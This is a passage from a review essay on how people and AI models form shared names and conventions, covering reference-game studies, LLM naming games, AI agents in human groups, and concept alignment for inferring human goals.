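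With the new instructions, the mixed pairs became slightly more accurate, but human pairs were still clearly more accurate and reused more of each other's words. Pairs of GPT-5 copies given the new instructions were brief and highly accurate. The researchers had adjusted the instructions by running games between copies, which may have slightly favoured those pairs.

The new style did make GPT-5 seem more human. The share of its partners who thought it was a person rose from 12% with the original instructions to 59% with the new ones. Among people whose partner really was a person, 84% thought so. A system can therefore sound like a good partner without being one, and people may not realise why the game is going badly.

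### Why other AI pairs got worse

In January 2026, a month before that study appeared, *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI pairs got worse with practice. It studied large vision-language models (LVLMs), which process both pictures and text, using photographs of 12 baskets, chosen because such baskets have no obvious individual names. The matcher had to put the baskets in the director's order, picking them from a set that included a few extras. The 89 pairs each played four rounds, kept the same roles throughout and could type as much as they liked. The AI partner was GPT-5.2, with its reasoning turned off so that it would reply quickly.

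| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Correct in round 1 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | Rose to over 90% |
| AI | AI | 18 | 92% | Fell to 77% |
| AI | Person | 17 | 85% | Fell by about 15 points a round |
| Person | AI | 22 | Lowest of the four | No clear change |

The human pairs settled on names such as "scary rodent", and one person called a basket "the one we worked hard on last time". The AI directors wrote long descriptions and sometimes added new details to one that had already worked. In later rounds, they occasionally described the baskets in the wrong order. Some human matchers asked their AI directors questions at first but then seemed to give up.

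The two studies differed in whether the models still had access to earlier pictures. Zeng and colleagues treated pictures as something a player sees only temporarily, so GPT-5.2 received the text of earlier rounds but not their pictures. A person can remember a basket that has left the screen, but a model has only its context, the material it receives with each request. GPT-5.2 could therefore read that a director had described a tall hamper with two small loop handles, but it had no picture to connect with those words. In Jones and colleagues' game, the earlier pictures stayed in the context.

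Members of both teams then worked together to find out why their results differed. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (June 2026), Zeng, Paige and colleagues kept the baskets and fixed roles but used five rounds. They also left the earlier pictures in the context, marked to show which choices had been right. They ran 40 games between copies of the same model, half with GPT-5.2 and half with GPT-5.5. Half the games used instructions like those in the January study, to give concise but informative descriptions. The other half used instructions like those in Jones and colleagues' second experiment, to use only one or two words in later rounds.

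Accuracy was high in all four conditions. The paper attributes the earlier disagreement to the style of prompting, but this explains only why some pairs shortened their descriptions and others did not. It cannot explain why the January pairs lost accuracy, because pairs given the January style of instructions now did well. Jones and colleagues' AI pairs had also reached 99% accuracy without being told to be brief. The missing pictures are the most likely cause of the loss, although the June study changed a few other things, including how the matcher saw its own progress.

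Reasoning may have made a difference too. In follow-up games with GPT-5.2's reasoning turned on, pairs got 92% to 100% correct in the last round. Zeng and colleagues saw no evidence of common ground in these games because accuracy did not rise steadily, but a pair that starts at 92% or 100% has little room to rise. Each setting also had only one or two games.

This weakens the January study as evidence about people and AI systems, because the AI partners in its mixed pairs also lacked the earlier pictures. The June study did not repeat the mixed games, so Jones and colleagues' result with GPT-5 is the better evidence that mixed pairs do worse.

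### Partners who never met

AI partners might use the same words because they have reached a conceptual pact, or because they are the same model given the same picture. To separate these explanations, Wang, Mishra and colleagues built a comparison from rounds played by partners who had never interacted (*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, June 2026).

The researchers had 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies play a game with 20 coloured tangram pieces, and used recordings of 42 human pairs who had played a spoken version. They then matched a round from one pair with a round from another pair that had the same target and came at nearly the same point in the game. Where possible, the two rounds also had the same number of turns and were alike in whether the guess was right. Combining the two rounds gave a matched pair, whose members both had experience describing the figure, but not with each other. If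 partners use the same words because of what they have worked out together, real pairs should share more wording than matched ones.

Human pairs settled on shared names. Wang and colleagues grouped similar expressions, such as "the angular piece" and "angular shape", and counted the turns containing an expression that both partners used. In real human pairs, about one turn in five did, and the odds were nearly seven times higher than in matched pairs. Odds seven times lower would correspond to about 3.5% of turns.

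For GPT-5, the share was 97.9% in real pairs and 98.2% in matched pairs. Two copies of a model can therefore give nearly the same description without having agreed on anything. So overlap in wording doesn't show that AI partners have formed a pact, even when it is as high as in Jones and colleagues' AI pairs.

The test still cannot rule out a weak pact. GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 words and people's about 7, so GPT-5 had many more chances to use a shared expression. If each word had a 6% chance of being part of a shared expression, a 7-word turn would contain one 35% of the time and a 59-word turn 97% of the time. A measure already near 100% cannot show much extra agreement between real partners. On another measure, which tracked how much shared wording appeared during a game, real AI pairs scored slightly higher than matched ones in the middle rounds.

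The AI pairs also had few chances to form pacts. Their game ended whenever a director revealed the target's two-letter tag, so they mentioned each figure only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5's failures came late in the games and interpret this as a sign that it didn't benefit from shared history. But a wrong guess only extended a round, and the 45 pairs had 45 failed rounds in total. Most games probably ended with their one failure, so the failures would come late regardless of what the models had learned.

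The accuracy of Jones and colleagues' AI pairs rose from 56% to 99%, so they must have learned something during their games. A matcher could have improved without seeing any figure the way the director did, by finding the earlier round with the same words and choosing the figure that was correct then. To test whether this knowledge is specific to a particular pair, researchers could replace one copy of the model with another that has played with the same figures in a different game, much as Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced human listeners.

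### The cost of speaking

Talking takes effort for people, so they have a reason to drop words they no longer need, but a language model has no such reason unless someone gives it one. In the June comparison of prompts, GPT-5.2 pairs asked to be concise but informative used about 1,250 words a round, and GPT-5.5 pairs used about 710. The blunt instructions cut these counts by 63% and 76%, to roughly 465 and 173 words.

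With the blunt instructions, GPT-5.5 used labels such as "rect picnic" and "tall cylinder". Its descriptions shrank from about five words per basket in the first round to under three in the fifth, when 97.5% of the choices were right. GPT-5.2 scored 92.5% in that round, and some of its short labels may have left out too much. A name like "dark round basket" fails if several baskets are dark and round, even if it is used consistently. Zeng and colleagues conclude that these models can shorten their descriptions when told to but do not work out for themselves when they should. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, such as the format of the replies, so the order to be brief may not account for the whole difference.

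In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, to favor short names. Two of the researchers had found in 2024 that several models understood a partner's shortened descriptions but kept producing long ones themselves.

In their method, one copy of the model, the speaker, describes a picture, and another, the listener, tries to pick it out from four. The speaker produces four descriptions of each picture, and the listener responds to each. Training then favours the shortest description that worked over any that were longer or failed. Suppose the listener finds the right picture from "a man with a red kite on a beach" and from "red kite", but not from "kite" or "beach". Training would favour "red kite" over the other three. The speaker also sees the earlier rounds, so it can learn that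 a detail needed at first may be unnecessary later.

In games with human listeners, the trained model's descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter over a game, while listeners' success rose by 16%. For tangrams, the descriptions became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. Listeners also responded faster to this model than to versions without a reward for brevity.

Both parts of the reward, success and brevity, were necessary. When rewarded only for success, the model gave accurate descriptions, but they became 7% longer over a game. Rewarding only brevity made its descriptions so uninformative that a simulated listener did little better than chance. A designer who only penalises long answers could therefore make a system worse to work with.

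The experiment shows that people can learn short names from a model that has a reason to use them, but not that both partners can build a pact together, because the model did all the describing and the person could only click. Vaduguru and colleagues say that the method needs no additional data from people. But for tangrams, they first had to train the model's vision component on human-written descriptions, because it could not otherwise describe the figures distinctly. Those descriptions may partly explain why people could understand the model's tangram names.

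The model's descriptions are probably long because writing more takes it no extra effort, but that does not explain why mixed pairs make more mistakes. When Jones and colleagues made GPT-5 as brief as a person in their second experiment, much of the gap in accuracy remained.

### Taking agreement for granted

A partner may also assume, without checking, that the other has understood. Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026) studied this in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, using recorded conversations in which one person guided another along a route and the two had slightly different maps. For example, one map might show two parked vans and the other only one, so both people could talk about "the parked van" while meaning different vans.

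Li and colleagues had small open models judge whether both people meant the same landmark at that point in the conversation, for 13,077 such expressions. The two people meant the same landmark in 72% of cases. With only the text of the conversation, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised 59% of the agreements and 68% of the cases without agreement. When it could also see both maps, it recognised 82% of the agreements but only 52% of the other cases. Describing the differences between the maps in words had almost the same effect. The model seemed to treat a landmark's presence on the maps as evidence that the two people had already agreed on it.

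These models were given other people's conversations and were much smaller than GPT-5, so this is only indirect evidence of how a capable model behaves with its own partner. Puzzle games provide more direct evidence. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, February 2026), 40 people worked with GPT-4.1, which predates GPT-5. A helper, who could see a pattern of four pieces, told a worker which pieces to choose from a set of 24 and where to put them. Each pair solved four puzzles that used the same pieces in different arrangements.

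The pairs did not get more accurate with practice, and the partners used fewer phrases in common over time. People and GPT-4.1 exchanged fewer corrections and questions when the helper couldn't see the worker's board. In earlier research, human pairs talked more in that situation to make up for what they could not see. GPT-4.1 also did not retain corrections. After one person told it to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, it placed the same piece the wrong way round in the next puzzle.

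The clearest shared names came from the model. GPT-4.1 referred to pieces by identifiers such as "ID 18", which its software needed to move them, and people adopted these. Two partners can use an identifier reliably even if they see the piece quite differently, so adopting one shows that they coordinated but not that they share a concept. Using identifiers also adds to the person's work, because a number is harder to remember from one puzzle to the next than a name based on what the piece looks like.

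In September 2026, *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley) used turns from these games to test newer models as workers. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 on 16.7%; GPT-5.5 was within that range. The researchers also asked the models separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one. When instructions went from very detailed to vague, the models' uncertainty rose from the equivalent of about 4 equally likely pieces to about 16. The models could express this uncertainty when asked, but they usually placed a piece without mentioning it. Adding similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the models' stated uncertainty.

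People did not make up for this. In the same study, 210 people read recorded exchanges and judged whether the AI worker had chosen the right piece. When they saw only its usual message, they accepted 78% of the wrong choices and could not tell right choices from wrong ones. When the message described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt whenever the choice was wrong, they accepted 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the right ones. But the researchers had used the correct answers to decide when to add doubt. Doubt based on the model's own uncertainty was poorly targeted and could do more harm than good.

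Unchecked assumptions probably cause many failures in open conversation, but they are a weaker explanation of Jones and colleagues' results. The matcher in their game could not ask questions, and both partners saw after every round whether they had understood each other. An AI director might still have wrongly assumed that a failed description was good enough. In the second experiment, though, GPT-5 did respond to whether a description had worked, and mixed pairs still lagged, so this explanation is less likely.

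### Seeing different things in the same figure

Jones and colleagues think people and GPT-5 lack a shared way of interpreting the figures, and a name like "leaping dancer" helps only a partner who can see a dancer in the figure. That would explain why two copies of GPT-5 could use short names successfully when a person and GPT-5 could not. The explanation also fits the human tangram games, where partners usually came to see each figure the same way.

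Some models have trouble seeing what people see in tangrams. Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, gave six models a person's first written description of a figure and had them pick the figure out of 12. They were right 15% to 39% of the time, while people were right 77% to 80% of the time. These were older models that match pictures with text and cannot hold a conversation, so the scores are weak evidence about GPT-5. The scores also don't show whether the models see the figures differently from people or just less well. GPT-5 may have been bad at recognising likenesses in black shapes, which would explain why even its copies understood each other only 56% of the time at first.

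The mismatch may also occur between different AI models. In the January basket game, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro ended at 50% correct whichever was the director. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ended at 63% with Claude as director and 8% with GPT-5.2 as director. Pairs of GPT-5.2 copies did better on average than these mixed pairs. But Zeng and colleagues ran each combination only once or twice, and the models did not have the earlier pictures.

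Other evidence suggests that models can understand names that people have agreed on. Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, found that both outsiders and vision-language models could interpret the names that human pairs had settled on. Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, found that models did substantially worse than people when they had no relevant earlier rounds to draw on, but improved dramatically when they had some. Even a model that couldn't see a figure as people do could learn from earlier rounds which words went with it.

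A simpler explanation for why mixed pairs improved so little is that people vary their wording more than GPT-5 does. A copy of GPT-5 repeats its descriptions almost exactly, which makes them easy to look up. Even in human pairs, only 43% of the words were shared from one description to the next. A human partner can follow the change from "ice skater" to "the skating one" because she sees the similarity, but a matcher that relies on finding the same words may fail.

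Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a model a person's descriptions in exactly the same words each time, along with feedback. If the model did as well as it does with a copy of itself, the rewording would explain its worse results with a person. If it kept making mistakes on figures that people recognise easily, a difference between how it and people see the figures would be a more likely explanation. None of these studies included that test, and GPT-5.5, the newest model in them, played full games only with copies of itself.

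## What happens to shared conventions when AI agents join human groups?

Two partners can use a name that only they understand, but a group needs a convention that all its members use and expect each other to use. Large groups of people tend to settle on labels that many members would have thought of anyway. AI agents could change which labels a group settles on, because copies of one model often produce almost the same description before they have agreed on anything.

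### The naming game

Researchers study conventions with the *naming game*, in which members of a group meet in random pairs and try to use the same name. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes the classic version, in which each player starts with an empty list of words. In each exchange, one player says a word. If it is on the listener's list, both players delete all their other words. If it isn't, the listener adds it. No player sees the whole group, but simulated players following these rules all end up with the same word. A group four times as large needs about eight times as many exchanges.

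In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play a version of this game, usually in groups of 24 copies of one model. In each exchange, two agents picked one of ten letters without seeing each other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five exchanges but did not mention a group.

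The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. Stronger models have since replaced all four. Groups of each model came to use a single letter, and all except the Llama 2 groups, which used the oldest model, did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

### Collective bias and committed minorities

Any letter would have worked equally well, but groups settled on some far more often than others. When "A" was available, most agents chose it from the start, so the group always settled on it. Groups also favoured particular letters even when individual agents had shown no preference.

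Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents came to favor M when choosing between the letters Q and M. Agents chose M 50.8% of the time with no history and 48.7% of the time after one exchange, both consistent with an even split. After two exchanges, the share rose to 56%. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. M therefore succeeded in more exchanges, which led more agents to use it. The researchers call this a collective bias, but it comes from how each agent responds to its history. A developer could detect it by testing a single agent with different histories, but not by looking only at its first choice.

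The researchers then tried to overturn settled conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes a similar experiment with 194 people, in which bots promoted a new name. Few people switched when bots made up less than 25% of the group, but 72% switched when the share was 25% or more. The threshold for language models varied much more. A single agent in a group of 48 could make copies of Llama 3 abandon the weaker letter, while the highest threshold, for Llama 2, was 67% of the group. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents.

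A follow-up by the same research group, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), used words for social categories. It recorded how likely four models were to choose each word after each possible history, and used these probabilities to simulate groups. When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial tendencies. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". In large enough groups, the same word won every time the group reached agreement.

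### Were the models recalling a known result?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the original experiment's code cut each agent's list down to the most recent name that had worked, which made agreement almost automatic. They also argued that the models might be reproducing research in their training data. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most models identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer predicted that play would converge on a single choice.

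In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues defended the list rule as part of the standard game. They pointed out that the rule explains how two agents agree, but not how pairs that first agreed on different letters all end up with the same one. They also asked the models who they were playing against, and every answer described a single opponent. An agent that followed the advice to stick with its first success would prevent the whole group from agreeing. An agent that remembered how such games end would still not know which letter should win, and the memory would not lead it to give up a settled convention.

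Barrie and Törnberg showed that the models had already learned about this kind of game, so the experiment is weak evidence that they could invent conventions without human examples to learn from. The reply showed that recalling the usual outcome cannot explain the collective bias or the reversals. Neither side showed how much the agents adjust to each other rather than start with the same preference.

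In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested this with small open models. When all agents saw the names in the same order, they agreed so fast that they hardly needed to adjust. When each agent saw its own shuffled list, seven of eight models still always agreed, but took about 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so list order cannot explain their result. Small changes to the prompt can still matter a lot. Groups of Phi-3 agents formed a convention in 90% of runs when the prompt described the agent in a sentence, and in none when it gave the same description as a table.

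### Memory and networks

In these games any two agents could meet, but members of real groups mostly deal with a few others. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash in fixed networks where each could meet only three neighbours. Some networks were well mixed, with short paths between agents. Others, labelled centralised, had longer paths and often tight clusters joined by a few agents. The agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 exchanges, and each of the 432 runs lasted 1,600 exchanges.

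| Network | Exchanges remembered | Matches at the end | Exchanges until the group settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well mixed | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Well mixed | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Centralised | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralised | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

A group counted as settled once the number of letters in use stayed close to its final level, even if several letters remained. More letters stayed in use in centralised networks than in well-mixed ones, and longer memory left more letters in both. The agents mostly chose the letter their partners had used most in the exchanges they remembered. In a tight cluster, a long memory quickly fills with the local letter, so neighbours agree while the wider group stays divided. Agents that linked different parts of a network matched their partners less often.

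The agents could choose any of the ten letters throughout, so the near-complete agreement in well-mixed networks also weakens Barrie and Törnberg's first objection. The centralised networks show how members can fail to notice that their group is divided. About nine in ten exchanges succeeded, so most members had little reason to suspect that others used a different letter.

### Groups of people and AI agents

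Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had people and AI agents form conventions together. Each group of 24 played 40 rounds. In every round, each member met a random partner, and each wrote one English sentence describing the same tangram, which never changed. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the sentences were. People earned more money for higher scores. They knew some partners might be AI agents, but not whether any were, or how many. The human participants came from universities in China and had passed a test of written English. The agents were copies of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model far behind the current best.

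The researchers measured agreement by averaging the similarity of all pairs of sentences from the last round, where identical sentences score 1.

| AI agents | People | Agreement | Pairs consisting of two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | 0% |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.751 | 1% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | 10% |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.594 | 24% |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | 55% |

Three agents seemed to help people agree. The agents moved further towards the people's initial wording than the people moved towards the agents', though with so few agents this could be chance. In the groups with 8 or more agents, the people moved further towards the agents' wording than the agents moved towards theirs. Chen and colleagues conclude that a few agents follow the people, an intermediate number pull the group in a second direction, and a large number draw people to the agents' wording.

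Members agreed with each other about equally well in the group with 3 agents and the group with 18, but the two groups used very different descriptions. Typical words were "rabbit" and "sit" in the first group, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" in the second. A language model rated how far each sentence likened the figure to something real, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings averaged 0.80 in the first group and 0.05 in the second, and ratings from two other models differed in the same direction. GPT-5 also tended to describe tangrams by their geometry when it played with one partner.

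Average similarity recovers with 18 agents partly because more than half the pairs then consist of two copies of the same model, which write similar sentences from the start. If those pairs had a similarity of 0.90 and all the others 0.51, the average would be about 0.73, even though pairs that included a person would be less similar than pairs in the all-human group. People did move towards the agents' wording, which probably also contributed to the recovery, but the overall score does not show how much.

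More seriously, the study seems to have had only one group per condition. Its 127 participants are exactly enough to fill one group for each of its eight conditions, which included three further versions of the group with eight agents. The statistical tests compare individual members, but members of a group influence each other, so the tests can't show whether another group with the same number of agents would behave the same way. By comparison, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), an experiment on choosing routes, had eight mixed groups for each share of AI agents. Chen and colleagues' pattern is plausible, but other researchers need to replicate it before anyone relies on particular percentages.

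### How the agents gained influence

Chen and colleagues think the agents had influence because they started out alike and changed little. Before any interaction, the agents' sentences were much more similar to each other than people's were. During the first 20 rounds, people adopted more of their partners' wording than the agents did. A person who keeps meeting agents therefore sees much the same description each time, while the agents receive many different descriptions from people.

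The results with a weaker model fit this explanation. When the researchers replaced the eight agents with copies of a smaller Qwen model, whose wording was less consistent, agreement rose from 0.534 to 0.725. The effect of a given share of agents therefore seems to depend on the model.

The researchers also traced where the words still in use at the end came from. They compared how often agents and people had used each word when it first appeared, adjusting for the number of each. A score of 50% means that neither group contributed more than its share. With eight agents, the agents scored 61%, so each agent used the lasting words about one and a half times as often as each person did. For clusters of sentences with similar content, the agents' score was only about 36%. With 18 agents, it was 100%, meaning no person used any of the lasting descriptions in the first few rounds after they appeared.

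Chen and colleagues describe this as influence on concepts as well as words. But they measured what people wrote, and people earned money for matching their partners' descriptions. Someone can write "an asymmetrical figure made of triangles" and still see a rabbit. This seems to have happened, since people reported agreeing less with the final description in the group with 18 agents than in the group with 3.

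People were also reluctant to adopt wording that they thought came from AI. After the game, they looked at nine of their exchanges, guessed whether each partner was a person or an AI agent, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to use the partner's description. They gave higher ratings to descriptions close to their own or to the group's average, and ratings about half a point lower when they thought the partner was an AI agent. In the group with 18 agents, this last difference reversed, which Chen and colleagues attribute to pressure to conform.

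That group had only six people, however. The researchers also collected all the ratings after the game, so the ratings don't show whether anyone's resistance weakened during it. And people may have guessed that a description came from AI because they disliked it.

### Who sets the categories?

In the experiments where minorities overturned conventions among people, researchers had to instruct or program those minorities. Copies of a model can have a similar effect without instructions because they describe things alike. A quarter of a group was enough to change a convention among people, but eight agents in a group of 24, a third of the total, did not take over. This is probably because they also adapted to their partners.

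Instructions can change that balance. When Chen and colleagues told the eight agents to keep their own wording, agreement fell by 9.6%, and the agents' influence on content relative to words more than doubled. When they told the agents to adopt their partners' wording, this relative influence fell by 43%, with no significant change in agreement. These results also come from single groups. If they hold up, a company that deploys agents could affect whose descriptions prevail by adding a few lines to a prompt that the other members never see. The groups that settled on "her" or "his" suggest that the choice of model could matter too.

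### Do people keep the words?

There is direct evidence that people keep using an AI system's words in their own speech after the interaction ends. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup", chosen at random for each person. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything about its choice of words.

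Yakura and colleagues also examined 737,083 hours of unscripted podcasts, in a study since extended to April 2026. They compared words that ChatGPT overuses with a mix of other words that had followed the same trend before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44% more common than this comparison predicted 13 to 18 months after the release. It later fell to 15% below the predicted level, perhaps because people had come to associate it with AI, while "meticulous" and "boast" stayed more common than predicted. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise in such words in unscripted speech, but warns that some may already have been spreading. Yakura and colleagues' comparison makes it less likely that this explains the whole rise.

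Developers may have encouraged the use of these words without meaning to. Xie and Alanwar review evidence that models overuse them because of reinforcement learning from human feedback rather than the text they were trained on. If so, the preferences of a fairly small group of raters have affected the way many other people speak.

People's language can also be more varied in groups that include AI. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) reports that people in mixed human-AI groups used a higher share of unique words than people in all-human groups. That task rewarded a search for new ideas, whereas Chen and colleagues paid people to match their partners.

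People can change their words without changing their categories. Someone who switches from "cup" to "mug" may still draw the line between mugs and bowls where she did before. The closest evidence on categories comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). In experiments with 1,401 people, interacting with biased AI systems made participants' own judgements more biased, and did so more than interacting with other people. The participants may have changed their categories, or they may have kept them and begun to apply them with a bias.

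## Does a closer match of concepts make cooperation work better?

Making an AI system's concepts more like people's is worth the work only if it helps people and the system achieve something together. If the concept-alignment thesis is right, it should help a great deal, because a system that misunderstands how people see a situation will also misunderstand what they want. Research on teams suggests the opposite, because partners who see things differently can catch each other's mistakes.

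### Inferring goals from behaviour

One way for a machine to learn what a person wants is to watch what she does. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer assumes that a person acts sensibly and works out which goals would best explain her behaviour. If *R* is a possible set of rewards (how much she values each outcome) and *ζ* is the path she took, then

P(*R* | *ζ*) ∝ P(*ζ* | *R*) × P(*R*)

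To calculate how likely the path is under *R*, the observer has to assume something about what she thought her actions would do. Most methods assume that she sees the situation as it really is. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that this is a mistake, because people plan with simplified pictures of a situation. They give the example of someone standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes that she knows what the lane is for might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. Their remedy is to infer her picture of the situation, *C*, together with her rewards:

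P(*R*, *C* | *ζ*) ∝ P(*ζ* | *R*, *C*) × P(*R*, *C*)

An example adapted from theirs shows the difference. Alice buys coffee in three parts of a city, each with a bakery and a fast-food restaurant. In the first, both are easy to reach, and she goes to the bakery. In the other two, the bakery is in a courtyard reachable only through an unlocked building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she takes the long way round to the fast-food restaurant. Suppose she goes to her favourite 90% of the time when she thinks she can reach both.

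| Possible explanation | Probability of her three choices |
|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery, knows the shortcut | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Prefers fast food, knows the shortcut | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Prefers the bakery, doesn't know the shortcut | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Prefers fast food, doesn't know the shortcut | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An observer who assumes that she knows the shortcut, and starts with no opinion about her tastes, will be 90% sure that she prefers fast food. One who starts out finding all four explanations equally likely will be 83% sure that she prefers the bakery. Even an observer who starts out thinking there is only a 10% chance that she doesn't know the shortcut will be 54% sure that she prefers the bakery.

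Rane and colleagues also use an earlier mathematical result to limit how much such a mistake can cost. If *γ* is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and *R*max is the largest reward for one step, the loss is at most

*γ* × *R*max ÷ (1 − *γ*)² × (the largest gap between the real situation and her picture of it)

The gap measures how differently the two predict the result of an action, on a scale from 0 to 2. With *γ* at 0.9 and *R*max at 1, the limit, which describes the worst case rather than the likely one, is 90 times the gap. But no two plans can differ in value by more than 20 under those settings, so the limit is informative only for gaps below about 0.22.

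The simulations show more directly that the mistake can happen. Simulated walkers crossed mazes made of dark blue blocks, some of which had light blue notches that a walker could pass through. Some walkers treated the notches as solid too. When such a walker preferred a goal that it could reach without notches in only one of three mazes, an observer that inferred only rewards was confident but wrong about the walker's preference. An observer that also inferred what the walker had noticed got the preference right.

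The researchers then gave the same task to 100 people, who watched replays of four walkers and judged whether each one preferred the pink goal to the yellow one and whether it realised that the notches were passable. Between 98% and 99% of participants got the preference right in the three easy cases, and 70% did in the hard one. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the observer that inferred both and at 0.76 with those of the other observer, but each correlation rests on only four cases. The instructions had told participants that a walker might overlook the notches and think a goal was out of reach, so the experiment shows that people can allow for someone else's limited understanding when prompted, but not whether they do so unprompted.

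This work supports one part of the thesis, that a wrong assumption about how a person sees a situation can lead to wrong conclusions about her values. It does not show that the two parties need the same concepts. The successful observer knew about the notches and the walker did not, but it still worked out what she wanted because it could represent how she saw the situation as well as how it did. Alice arguably lacks a fact rather than a concept, since she knows what an unlocked door is but doesn't know that this one is unlocked. The walkers who treat a block and its notches as a single obstacle come closer to having a different category.

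### Robots that lack the right feature

The claim that a closer match of concepts improves cooperation is better supported when a machine cannot represent what a person cares about. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) explains the problem. A person corrects or ranks a robot's movements based on the features she notices, while the robot interprets her feedback using the features it has. If the two sets differ, the robot may learn the wrong rewards.

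Suppose a robot carries coffee across a desk, and its owner pushes the arm away from her laptop. If the robot represents only the cup's height and its distance from her, it can explain the push only as a preference about height or distance. It may then carry the next cup at the new height, straight over the laptop. More corrections of this kind will not help, because the robot cannot consider the right explanation until it can represent where the laptop is.

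Designers cannot list in advance every feature that might matter to someone, so researchers have tried to have robots learn the features from people. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) reviews earlier methods, in which people selected features, helped to construct them or judged how similar things were. Most of these methods needed a handmade list of features or worked only with simple inputs such as positions. The paper's own method starts from camera images and uses people's preferences to adjust how the robot represents those images. *What Matters to You?* (2023) sets up the problem in a similar way. It assumes that a person attends only to the parts of a scene that bear on her task and preferences, and asks which visual representation the robot should use before it learns any rewards. Under this approach, the robot needs to share only the distinctions that her preferences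 depend on.

### Teachers who see things as their students do

Shared concepts should also help when one partner explains something to another. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues tested this in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (2024), using items arranged on a grid. A simulated teacher revealed one labelled example from each category, and the student labelled the rest. The researchers reduced the match between teacher and student by shuffling the items on the teacher's grid, so that items close together for the teacher could be far apart for the student.

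A teacher whose concepts don't match the student's can mislead the student with examples that are all correct. Suppose six items are in a row, with items 1 to 3 in category A and items 4 to 6 in category B, and the student gives each item the label of the nearest example. If the teacher reveals the labels of items 2 and 5, the student will label all the others correctly. But if the teacher reveals items 1 and 4 because they look most typical to the teacher, the student will put item 3 in category B because it is next to item 4.

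Simulated students who followed this rule did better with a better-matched teacher at any given error rate, unless that rate was very high. The researchers then had 480 people learn from simulated teachers at six levels of match. Some saw a blank grid and others saw stick-figure dinosaurs. People did about as well with a teacher who had a match of 0.3 and made no errors as with one who had a match of 0.8 and an error rate of 40%.

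That comparison is partly hypothetical, because every participant had a teacher who made no errors, and the researchers calculated afterwards how people would have done with wrong labels. Real students might notice that some labels look odd and stop trusting the teacher. The benefit was also less consistent when each column of the grid was a category. In that case, the correlation between match and accuracy was 0.86 for the dinosaurs but only 0.59 for the blank grid, and the lower figure is not statistically significant with six levels of match. Some participants seemed to expect other patterns and labelled the grid like a tiled floor.

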